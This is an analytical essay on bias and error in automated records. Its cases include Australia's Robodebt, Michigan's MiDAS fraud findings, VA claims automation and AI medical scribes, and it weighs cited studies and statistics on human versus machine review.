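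Before Robodebt, a staff member investigated when the system flagged a possible overpayment. Redden describes how the scheme dropped this step and left recipients to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from seven years earlier. The number of notices reportedly rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the public had heavily criticised the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reported that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that the government agreed in 2020 to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims. That year, the government also reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging.

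*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate inquiry report, estimated that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, roughly 4,000 dollars each. The government pursued about 381,000 of those people for almost 752 million dollars. A statement by the Prime Minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims and quotes the Commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

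Commissioner Catherine Holmes's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Her inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. None of this required artificial intelligence. Officials decided to divide a number by 26 and treat the result as evidence, and hundreds of thousands of people were sent letters based on it.

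### What a summary drops

A record can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because the writer may have left out something the next reader needs. In medicine, that missing detail is often age, since a drug that is safe for adults may harm a child. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models keep age when they summarise research. The researchers collected 44 systematic reviews, articles that gather the studies on a medical question, covering about 1,200 studies in total. Each review concerned children, adults under 60 or people of 60 and over.

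Three models read the abstracts of the studies behind each review and wrote a new abstract for it. The researchers then compared the age terms in the model's version with those in the published one:

retention = published age terms that the model kept / all published age terms

unsupported share = the model's age terms with no match in the published version / all the model's age terms

| Model | Measure | Children | Adults | Older adults |
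|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Retention | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| | Unsupported | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Retention | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| | Unsupported | 58% | 74% | 11% |
| Longformer | Retention | 91% | 45% | 95% |
| | Unsupported | 33% | 18% | 7% |

All three models' summaries kept the most information about older people and the least about adults under 60. Medical writers may treat adults under 60 as the normal patient and mention their age less prominently, but the study didn't investigate causes. Each age group had only 14 or 15 reviews, and the statistical tests compared the models, not the age groups. The evidence is therefore stronger for Longformer's poor result for adults than for the general ranking of age groups.

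The published abstracts are an imperfect standard too. One model mentioned prisoners in a summary about helping young adults to stop smoking, and the researchers counted this as unsupported because the published abstract didn't. If one of the studies did involve prisoners, the mention was accurate and the human reviewers had left it out.

Standard quality scores barely reflected these differences. BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, was 0.80 for Longformer's summaries about adults and 0.81 for those about older people, although the model kept 45% of the age terms for adults and 95% for older people. Telling the models which age group the studies concerned didn't reliably help. For adults, GPT's retention fell from 81% to 62%, while Qwen's rose from 78% to 93%, but Qwen also added more unsupported terms. All of these models are far weaker than the strongest ones of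 late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. A hospital would still need to run the same test on a current model, because a general quality score may not reveal the problem.

### When one record feeds the next

A Robodebt figure began as an estimate, but by the time it reached a private debt collector, it was treated as a debt. Records tend to lose their history in this way as they pass between systems, and a later user may not know which entries someone observed and which ones software filled in.

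Developers often start with a model that another organisation has trained, and Bechmann and Bowker warn that its biases may be undocumented. A team could check its own data carefully and still inherit bias from data it has never seen.

Biased decisions also affect which records exist later. Barocas and Selbst observe that an employer who has discriminated against a group will have few records of its members doing the job well. Software trained on those records has little chance to learn what a successful worker from that group looks like. Similarly, the applicants St George's wrongly rejected never took its exams, so it had no results from them to show that it had been wrong.

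The error can grow as well. In the earlier example of two groups, software caught 95% of the true cases in Group A and 75% in Group B. Suppose each new system learns from the previous one's records and misses the same proportions again. Leaving false positives aside, a condition that affects 20% of both groups would appear as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
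| First system's records | 19% | 15% | 4 points |
| Second system's records | 18% | 11% | 7 points |
| Third system's records | 17% | 8% | 9 points |

This is a pessimistic assumption. A second system that reproduced its training records perfectly would keep the gap at four points, and a test against those records would show no errors.

### Didn't clerks do all this?

A supporter of automation can fairly reply that most of these faults predate it. Paper forms had too few boxes, staff at St George's discriminated before the program did, and registration clerks misspelt names. Bias is also harder to prove in people than in automated systems, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue. So finding bias in an automated record doesn't prove that automation made things worse. Proving that would require comparing the system with the people it replaced.

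Poor categories, inherited prejudice, incomplete databases and bad matches are mainly problems of scale. A designer's bad rule affects every case in the country, while a clerk using the same rule affects only the cases she handles. Clerks could have averaged incomes by hand, but they could hardly have done it for 20,000 notices a week. Clerks also differ, so someone treated unfairly at one office may be treated better at another. A single program removes that chance because it rejects a second application for the same reason as the first.

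When an error is built into a central system, a single decision can at least correct it. Australia made one decision to cancel the debts it had calculated by averaging people's income, though this came years after the public began to object.

Other faults have no close equivalent in the old system. Software can learn a rule that no person chose or knows about, whereas a prejudiced clerk could in principle describe the rule she applies, even if she would deny applying it. Software can also fill in a missing income with an average, and unless the designers label that figure, nobody can tell by looking that it wasn't reported. Clerks guess at missing figures too, but a supervisor can ask them where a number came from.

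The largest change is that automation removes the person who might have noticed a mistake. An investigator who telephoned the woman in the Robodebt example would have learned within minutes that she had lost her job halfway through the year. Instead, she had to discover the mistake herself after receiving a letter demanding money.

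## The case for keeping a person answerable for each record

Some critics of automation conclude from cases such as Robodebt that an agency should keep a person responsible for every record, even when software drafts it. They argue that a person can notice when an entry makes no sense, ask whoever it concerns, explain the decision, and face consequences for carelessness. This argument doesn't depend on people making fewer mistakes than machines.

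Khadija Cole's case in Michigan shows what a person checking a record might notice. The state's unemployment agency recorded that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014 while claiming benefits. She could have been on a fixed salary, or somebody could have divided a quarter's wages by 13. An investigator could have phoned the employer to check. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so the agency may have been right about her, but if the weekly figures were only an average, it had little basis for them.

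### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff viewed finding fraud as "too punitive" and were reluctant to do it. Supporters of human review might call that reluctance a safeguard.

*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. The software compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer hadn't broken the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income. When wages and benefits overlapped, it flagged the case and sent the claimant a questionnaire, which asked whether she had intentionally given false information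 and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. If she chose "I needed the money" from the list of answers to the second question, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud, even if she had answered no to the first. It also recorded fraud if she didn't reply within 10 days, or 14 days by post.

Some people had little chance of replying in time. The agency either posted the questionnaire to an online account and sent an email that didn't mention fraud, or mailed it to the last address on file. The software reviewed claims going back six years, so some recipients had long since stopped claiming. If letters came back, the agency kept writing to the same address. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and many learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

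*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt. When they challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that the state had no supporting evidence. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

### With and without an investigator

The most quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early check of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count. It covers 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, and separates those the computer resolved alone from those it passed to an investigator.

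| | Computer alone | Passed to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The gap may exaggerate how much the investigators helped. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply, whether or not she had committed fraud. MiDAS had acted on that ground in most of the fraud cases that the US Department of Labor examined, so this blanket rule probably accounts for part of the 85%. The agency also didn't assign cases to investigators at random. It may have sent them cases with better evidence, which would make their results look better, or more difficult cases, which would make their results look worse.

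The two columns may not separate decisions made by people from those made by software. Staff could apply the same decision rules as MiDAS. The agency estimated that only 14.8% of its findings had potentially come from what the claimants' lawyers called "auto-adjudication", although the computer-only column contains 64% of the cases in the table. One employee swore that she had decided a man's case herself, but the file showed that the software had closed it about four hours after a member of staff opened it.

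In most of the reversed cases, the agency still found that the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to, but decided that she hadn't intended to cheat. An investigator might establish intent by talking to the claimant, but MiDAS had no way to assess it.

The 44% reversal rate is a problem for supporters of human review because staff had some involvement in these cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among them. In 72% of these reversals, which made up about a third of all the staffed cases reviewed by then, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff could have questioned the average but let it stand. In another 15%, the agency reversed its finding after reaching the claimant and learning something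 new, which supports the idea that somebody should have asked the claimant earlier.

Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Trained staff now investigate and decide every case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). A critic quoted by Metro Times said that people were now applying many of the same "abusive standards".

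The claimants also had trouble holding anybody personally responsible. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. The four claimants still in the case had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such procedures were unlawful. The state paid the refunds and the settlement.

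### What the law requires

In November 2015, the Department of Labor found that Michigan had violated the Social Security Act by, among other things, finding deliberate fraud without having staff assess a claimant's credibility and intent. The district judge thought that averaged wages could be an acceptable reason to investigate an overpayment, but he wrote that a fraud finding based only on a conflict with those averages was "neither fair nor impartial".

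Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that software makes about people on its own. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a proposal to amend the regulation was still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026, after disagreement over its content delayed a vote. Rules for fully automated decisions can be hard to apply when it's unclear whether a person or software made the decision. In Michigan, for example, a staff member might open a file, and software would do the rest overnight.

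The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed that duty. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the delay covers stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duty will apply to them from 2 December 2027, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. The delay is partly meant to give standards bodies time to finish turning the legal requirements into practical procedures.

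### Veterans' benefits

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software heavily for two kinds of claim but keeps a person in charge of only one, disability claims. For these, a program gathers evidence from a veteran's files and produces a summary sheet, which an employee called a rater uses to decide the claim. At a congressional hearing on 13 July 2026, a VA official said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported this assurance alongside staff complaints that the technology was producing incorrect information. Representative Nikki Budzinski told the hearing that some examiners felt like an "unpaid software tester" (FedScoop, *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*). In November, Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans'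 claims soar*, reported that employees were still blaming an automated tool for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

Staff complaints don't provide an error rate, and mistakes may have other causes. The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, reported in spring 2026 that the VA had processed 84% of whole claims correctly over three months. Accuracy on individual medical issues was about 94%, down from nearly 97% in early 2022. Over the same period, the department hired thousands of inexperienced processors and required long hours of overtime. A former rater called the summary sheets "really hit or miss". They let him handle more claims, but he often had to correct an error or find evidence the software had missed.

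The VA holds raters to account by checking three to five randomly chosen claims from each rater every month. If a typical rater gets 16% of claims wrong, a check of four will find no errors about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). These checks can measure the accuracy of the whole department, but one month's check is a weak test of a single rater.

Software can process a claim for death benefits from a veteran's family without anybody looking at the case. It can read the application and death certificate, grant the benefit, authorise payment and send the letter. It passes any claim it can't grant to staff, so nobody gets an automatic refusal. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of an estimated 8,100 automated grants made in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at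 least 190 of the 8,100 involved improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. The reasons included a failure to check whether the claimant was eligible.

The explanations for the automated decisions were much worse. At least 8,000 cases had a legal or procedural fault in the decision or the letter. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and at least 7,000 notices omitted findings in the family's favour, which are supposed to bind later decision-makers. The "Findings of Facts" section of a letter typically referred the family to a generic attachment about the law.

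A VA analyst noticed part of this problem early, reporting in April 2020 that the automated decisions listed no evidence except the death certificate. The department closed the report the same month without acting on it. In later quality checks, it looked at whether the software had reached the right outcome and mostly ignored whether the decisions were explained. The inspectors reviewed only automated cases, though, and officials told them that human processors often skipped the required long explanations as well.

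In the PACT Act of 2022, which expanded veterans' benefits, Congress told the VA to plan its new systems around several principles, one of which was that automation "should not be end-to-end". The VA didn't disclose in the plan it submitted that software was already granting some death benefits without human involvement.

### Medicare's trial of automated review

Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, is testing AI on prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The trial is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued the government for information about it in March 2026. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced the release of more than 800 pages of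 records on 27 October and said that an earlier batch showed delays, denials of care and reports of patient harm.

The group is campaigning for tighter legal limits on automated decisions, and its conclusions go further than a list of denials can support. A program set up to reduce wasteful treatment will deny some requests even if it works perfectly. To judge the software, an investigator would need doctors to review the same requests without seeing its recommendations, and would then need to follow up on patients who went without treatment.

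### When reviewers go along with the machine

A reviewer may accept the software's output without checking it. This tendency, called automation bias, would leave an agency paying for human review that produces few corrections.

Some evidence from real work comes from the VA, where inspectors in 2023 checked two batches of 30 summary sheets that software had prepared for high blood pressure claims. *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) reports that 37% of the first batch and 57% of the second were deficient, or 28 of the 60 sheets. The inaccuracies led raters to wrong decisions in more than a quarter of the claims, or at least 16. On those figures, more than half of the faulty sheets led to a wrong decision, even though a person had reviewed every sheet. The VA later improved the software.

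According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), each sheet carried a warning that the system didn't check every source of medical information, and raters were still required to search the evidence themselves. The review wasn't an experiment, so it can't show how many mistakes the same raters would have made without the sheets. To measure that, the VA would have to give identical files to two groups of raters and include the software's summary for only one group.

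Some mistakes are also hard to see in a finished record. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of speech recognition in medical notes and concluded that using it without human oversight is unsafe. But it also describes errors that a tired doctor could easily read past, such as "left" for "right", or "one" for "none". In one study, two commercial systems lost or garbled more than 90% of sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", and a sentence that is missing a patient's "uh-uh" may still read normally.

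A signature can mean little if the person signing is in a hurry. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) followed a complaint that an employee in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day. At 200 a day, the employee would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. Generative AI may make careful checking even harder. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, warned a July hearing that even the designers of generative AI may not fully understand how it produces its output (*VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas, 2026).

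Reviewers who do disagree with the software can reintroduce human prejudice. Suppose the software wrongly flags 50 people for fraud in each of two groups of equal size. A reviewer phones most of those flagged in the first group and clears 40. She is more suspicious of the second group, makes fewer calls and clears 20. Her review reduces false accusations in both groups, but leaves 10 people in the first and 30 in the second still accused. The software's errors affected both groups equally, but after the review, people in the second group are three times as likely to be falsely accused. Similar discretion may also have contributed to conventional lenders' lower approval rates for Black-owned firms during the pandemic.

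### Better ways to use a reviewer

Supporters of human review can accept much of this and change how reviewers work. One option is blind second entry, in which a person makes the record without seeing the machine's version and someone else settles any differences. If the person and the machine each get 5% of yes-or-no entries wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 9.5% of entries and make the same mistake on 0.25%. If the person instead checks the machine's entries and misses 57% of its errors, roughly the share of faulty VA sheets that led to wrong decisions, about 2.9% of all entries will stay wrong.

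In the studies of ordinary data entry pooled by Garza and colleagues, having two people type the data only about halved the error rate. Almost no errors should have remained if the typists' mistakes had been unrelated and a third person had always settled differences correctly. The typists were also copying data, which is easier than judging a claim. A person and a machine may share fewer mistakes than two typists do, but not if both rely on the same averaged wages. Blind entry also requires a person to do the whole job again, so an agency that used it for every record would save no labour.

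It's cheaper to have people review only the doubtful cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves injury codes to staff when the software's confidence score is too low, and the VA sends death claims to staff when the software can't grant them. The VA's results suggest this can work reasonably well for the decision itself. But the inspectors found that the software couldn't identify cases that needed a fuller explanation, so it couldn't send them to a person. MiDAS had a related problem, because averaging produces an exact weekly figure even when nobody knows what the claimant earned. An agency can reduce this risk by also choosing cases for review according to the harm a mistake would do, and by requiring a person to investigate every accusation of fraud, however high the software's confidence score.

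The person a record describes often knows more than any reviewer, which is the argument for giving her a right to see and correct it. Michigan's experience suggests that such corrections are valuable and that a formal right to appeal isn't enough. In the year to September 2016, judges changed the agency's decision in 41% of all the cases that reached them, although people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Yet claimants had resolved only 4,955 of the MiDAS-era fraud cases, about 7%, through appeals. The agency later reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed.

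To use the right, people have to know that the record exists and what evidence it rests on. The VA's automated letters to families listed evidence in entries such as "The application", with no form number or date, so a widow who had sent in several documents couldn't tell which ones the department had considered. Michigan could have tried to reach claimants before it recorded fraud, instead of treating a failure to reply as an admission. Even when it reconsidered its decisions, it had trouble reaching people. In October 2016, an employee mailed a new decision to claimant Kristen Mendyk, and it came back as undeliverable, like several of the agency's earlier letters to her.

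## Are machine-made records less biased than human ones?

Medical notes are the best place to compare machine-made records with human ones, because doctors still write many of them while AI scribes draft others. But the comparison is awkward, because researchers have mostly checked doctors' notes for prejudiced wording and AI scribes' drafts for lost or misheard information.

### Doubt in doctors' notes

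In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes for signs that the writer didn't believe the patient. About 12,000 clinicians at one US health system wrote the notes between 2016 and 2023. Some of the terms they searched for cast doubt on a patient's honesty, such as "claims", "insists" and "malingering". Others cast doubt on a patient's ability to describe their own illness, chiefly "poor historian", a medical phrase for someone who gives an unreliable account.

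The researchers had people label example sentences and trained a language model on them. A word search wouldn't have worked, because "insists" suggests disbelief in "he insists he has stopped drinking" but not in "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist." The model's overall accuracy was 92%.

Doubting terms appeared in only 0.82% of notes. Based on the study's counts, they appeared in about 11 of every 1,000 notes about Black patients and 7 of every 1,000 about White patients. Differences in age, insurance, diagnosis and hospital department account for part of this gap. After adjusting for them, Beach and colleagues found that the odds of a doubting term were 29% higher for Black patients. Because these terms are so rare, odds and probability are nearly the same, so the adjusted gap is roughly two extra notes per 1,000. Black patients were also less likely to get a compliment such as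 "good historian".

The pattern didn't extend to every minority. Notes about Asian patients expressed less doubt than notes about White patients, and notes about Hispanic patients expressed about the same amount. Terms for drug-seeking were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about other patients. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid those terms because they know the stereotype, which would mean people can suppress a bias once they are aware of it.

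Two notes in 1,000 may understate the problem. Patients had more than eight notes each on average, and one note that casts doubt on a patient can influence every doctor who reads it later. The software also searched only for blunt expressions, so it missed "she says she has a headache" and quotation marks around a patient's words, both of which smaller studies had found more often in Black patients' notes. If the software's mistakes were equally common for each race, as Beach and colleagues assume, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

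A more serious limitation is that nobody checked whether the doubts were justified. Some patients do lie or misremember, and a doctor may need to record that. A doctor may also call a patient a "poor historian" after asking poor questions. The study is good evidence that clinicians write about Black and White patients differently, and prejudice is a likely reason, but it can't show how many of the notes were wrong.

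### Misheard words

An AI scribe may fail to recognize what a patient says, even though it doesn't judge her honesty. In 2024, Zolnoori and colleagues tested speech recognition systems on conversations between home-care nurses and their patients. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) gives the median word error rates for three of the systems.

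| System | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general transcription | 50% | 33% |
| Amazon's medical transcription | 54% | 37% |
| OpenAI's Whisper | 72% | 75% |

Whisper had no significant racial gap, but only because its transcripts were very poor for everyone. In a commentary in *Beyond Time Saved*, Ronquillo (2026) says that all the tested systems did significantly worse for Black patients, which is hard to reconcile with the Whisper figures. The test results are now out of date. No clinic could use a scribe that got half the words wrong, and the technology has improved a great deal.

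A racial gap in transcript errors also doesn't necessarily produce an equal gap in the notes. In a 2025 test of AI scribes by Taylor Anderson and colleagues, transcripts had about 14 errors for each note, but only a fifth of those errors reached the note. The language model that writes the note can work out many misheard words from context, and others don't matter. This could shrink a racial gap, but the gap could remain if the words lost from one group's speech are harder to guess. Alabbad and Alhoshan describe an experiment in which a language model corrected transcripts of accented English. It reduced errors overall but didn't consistently close the gap between speakers from different regions.

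Hardly anyone has published a comparison of current scribes' finished notes by patients' race and language. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, a different article from Ronquillo's, examined six evaluations of scribes in real clinics, and none broke down results by language or demographic group. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations, so other evaluations may include such a breakdown. But one of the six covered about 2.5 million appointments, so a shortage of patients can't explain why it had none.

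### Eleven scribes and 18 clinicians

The Veterans Health Administration has made one of the most direct comparisons between people and recent AI scribes. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from its recordings of five simulated primary-care visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, judging ten qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness, for a maximum of 50 points. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) lists the average scores.

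| Visit | Difficulty in the recording | Clinicians | AI scribes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Loud background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure | None of these | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 (not significant) |
| New patient | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 (not significant) |

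The scribes got their two best scores in the visits with accented speech. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that accents are harmless, because each visit was about a different problem. The pharmacy consultation may have been easy to write up, and the test didn't include a version of it without the accent. Only a handful of clinicians wrote up each visit, so a real gap of three points could also have failed to reach significance.

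Background noise did far more damage. Although noise isn't a trait of the patient, it could still produce a bias if some groups are more often treated in noisy places. Its effect seems to depend on the product or the kind of noise, since *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated all six of the scribes it tested "excellent" at ignoring it. Several did poorly with interruptions or more than two speakers, which would be a problem for patients who bring a relative to help.

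The raters also scored the notes on freedom from bias, and the scribes did worse by 0.7 points out of five. This is limited evidence of bias because the figure pools all the visits, including the noisy one, and reflects the raters' impressions of individual notes. It doesn't measure whether the scribes served one group of patients worse than another.

The clinicians in the Veterans Health Administration's test had an advantage because, as Federal Practitioner notes, they weren't writing in a real clinic, where a doctor may finish a note hours later from memory. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial that compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments. The scribe scored slightly higher, with 37.1 points out of 40 against the clinicians' 34.6. The clinicians' notes were a little more accurate, but the scribe's were more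 thorough and better organised. That conflicts with the Veterans Health Administration's test, where the scribes did worst on thoroughness. Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but the conflict would make sense if busy clinicians leave out things that they would include in a test.

Neither comparison shows much about differences between groups, but a larger one does, at least for age. In *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, Morey and colleagues compared an AI scribe with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. The notes were about equally good for adults, but the AI scribe's were worse for children, which a hospital checking only adult patients would have missed.

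### Accents, speech impairments and interpreters

To isolate the effect of accent, the simulation in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* regenerated five acted consultations from their transcripts, using every pairing of seven voices for doctor and patient. Neither the patient's accent nor the doctor's had a significant effect on the total number of errors in the scribe's summaries. Most errors were omissions, and these were slightly more common when the doctor had a Chinese or Indian accent.

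Keeping the words the same makes the test fair but leaves out part of the problem. People from different communities may also use different words and grammar, and a scribe could handle an unfamiliar accent but get an unfamiliar expression wrong. The voices were also recorded under controlled conditions, without a crying child or a bad microphone. The result suggests that accent alone may no longer matter much in a quiet room, but it doesn't overturn the earlier findings about Black patients at home.

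Results were less reassuring for people with speech impairments. Recognition was almost perfect for people with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder, but much worse for people with a phonological impairment, who leave out or swap speech sounds in regular patterns. Few patients have this impairment, but those who do could get a poor note at every visit.

Patients who need an interpreter face a different risk, because interpreters make mistakes. More than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI scribes, in the versions available in August 2025, on recordings of five scripted consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or parent, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors.

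| Interpreter's errors that reached the note | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| When interpreting the patient | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| When interpreting the clinician | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

In one script, the interpreter translated a boy's itchy throat into English as a burning throat, and both notes said "burning". In another, the patient said she didn't hear well and had a ringing in her ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and Scribe A added that the patient had "no other hearing problems".

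The notes preserved clinicians' words much better, probably because the scribes used the original English. When the interpreter told a patient to take Tylenol every four hours, both notes gave the clinician's instruction of every six. They accurately reflected what the clinician said, but not that the patient went home with the wrong instructions. In another case, a clinician asked about black stools and blood in the stool, but the interpreter asked only about blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that she had neither.

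These errors affect only people who need an interpreter, so they fit the definition of bias. But they don't show that the scribes are worse than doctors. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would have recorded all ten of the interpreter's mistakes in the patients' words, because she would have understood only the interpreter. Scribe A corrected two of the ten from the original Spanish, including a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out. The study used 20 scripted errors and had no clinicians' notes for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes are better or worse than doctors. It does suggest that a scribe with good Spanish could eventually make this group's records more accurate than they have ever been.

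### What doctors change in the draft

In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the versions doctors signed, using 66,297 sections of notes from outpatient clinics in California. They searched both versions for 251 terms that earlier research had classed as stigmatising, meaning the terms might present a patient as difficult, dishonest or to blame.

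| | AI draft | Doctor's final version |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with at least one listed term | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| Total uses of listed terms | 19,877 | 23,116 |

Doctors removed 4,014 uses of these terms and added 7,253. If they had mainly been correcting the machine's bias, they would have removed more uses than they added.

The percentages mean little. The most common term in the drafts was "control", which made up about a third of all uses, but doctors routinely write about controlling blood pressure or diabetes. The list also included "non-alcoholic" and "failure", which often appears in "heart failure". Beach and colleagues found doubting terms in fewer than 1% of notes, and most of the difference between the two studies must come from how they chose and checked their terms.

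The individual edits are more informative. Doctors added "states" 1,176 times and removed it 67 times. They added "apparently" 853 times, although it wasn't among the 30 most common terms in the drafts. Both words can distance the writer from what a patient says. Doctors also added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and they added "poor historian", "unreliable" and "adamant" to a few notes. They removed words including "drunk", "skeptical" and "demanding".

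Some additions were surely right, since the next doctor needs to know if a patient refused a test. The drafts also contained wording that cast doubt on patients. "Believes" was their second most common listed term, and a phrase like "the patient believes she had a fever" suggests that she may not have had one. The study left out about 32,000 drafts with no matching final text, and doctors may have rejected some of these for their wording.

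The larger gap in the evidence is that Zhou and colleagues didn't compare patients by race. Doctors may have added doubting words equally to everyone's notes, which would have made the notes harsher but not more unequal. Or they may have added them mostly to Black patients' notes, as the older notes would suggest. The researchers had paired texts that showed each change, so adding race to the analysis would take fairly little work.

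Automation bias would affect this too. A doctor who accepts drafts without reading them adds no prejudice, but she doesn't restore what the scribe missed. Topaz told Federal Practitioner that omissions are the most common mistake and are harder to spot than invented details.

### Guessing what a group would think

An annotation task may have no objectively correct answer. For example, whether a comment is toxic depends partly on how the people it targets would take it, which an annotator from outside the group has to guess. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines when language models predict this better than people do.

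They split an annotator's bias into two parts. *Representation bias* comes from having the wrong people in mind. An older annotator guessing how young people would take the slang word "slay" may think only of the few she knows. *Processing bias* comes from how she turns her idea of those people into an answer. She might remember a young relative using the word and still read it as violent, because that is what it means to her.

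An annotator estimating how a group would judge a comment can be biased in whom she pictures and in how she reads a word, and these two biases can reinforce each other. Suppose 60% of the group would call a comment toxic. If each bias lowers her estimate by 10 percentage points, she guesses 40%. Statisticians usually square errors, which gives large ones more weight, so her squared error is 20² = 400. If the second bias had instead raised her estimate by 5 points, she would have guessed 55%, and her squared error would be only 25. Amin and colleagues argue that people's two biases tend to run in the same direction because the company someone keeps shapes both. In a language model, the picture of the group comes mainly from the original training data and the way it answers comes mainly from later training and instructions, so the two biases are less likely to run in the same direction.

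Asking more people helps only up to a point. When k annotators guess and someone averages their answers, the expected squared error is:

(r + p)² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

Here r and p are the average representation and processing biases, V is the variance of individual guesses around their average, and c is the correlation between annotators' errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

The researchers tested this on 120 online comments, each already judged by at least 50 members of the relevant group. Other people and several language models then guessed what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. For all three groups, a single guess from a GPT model was closer to the actual percentage than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to guess too low.

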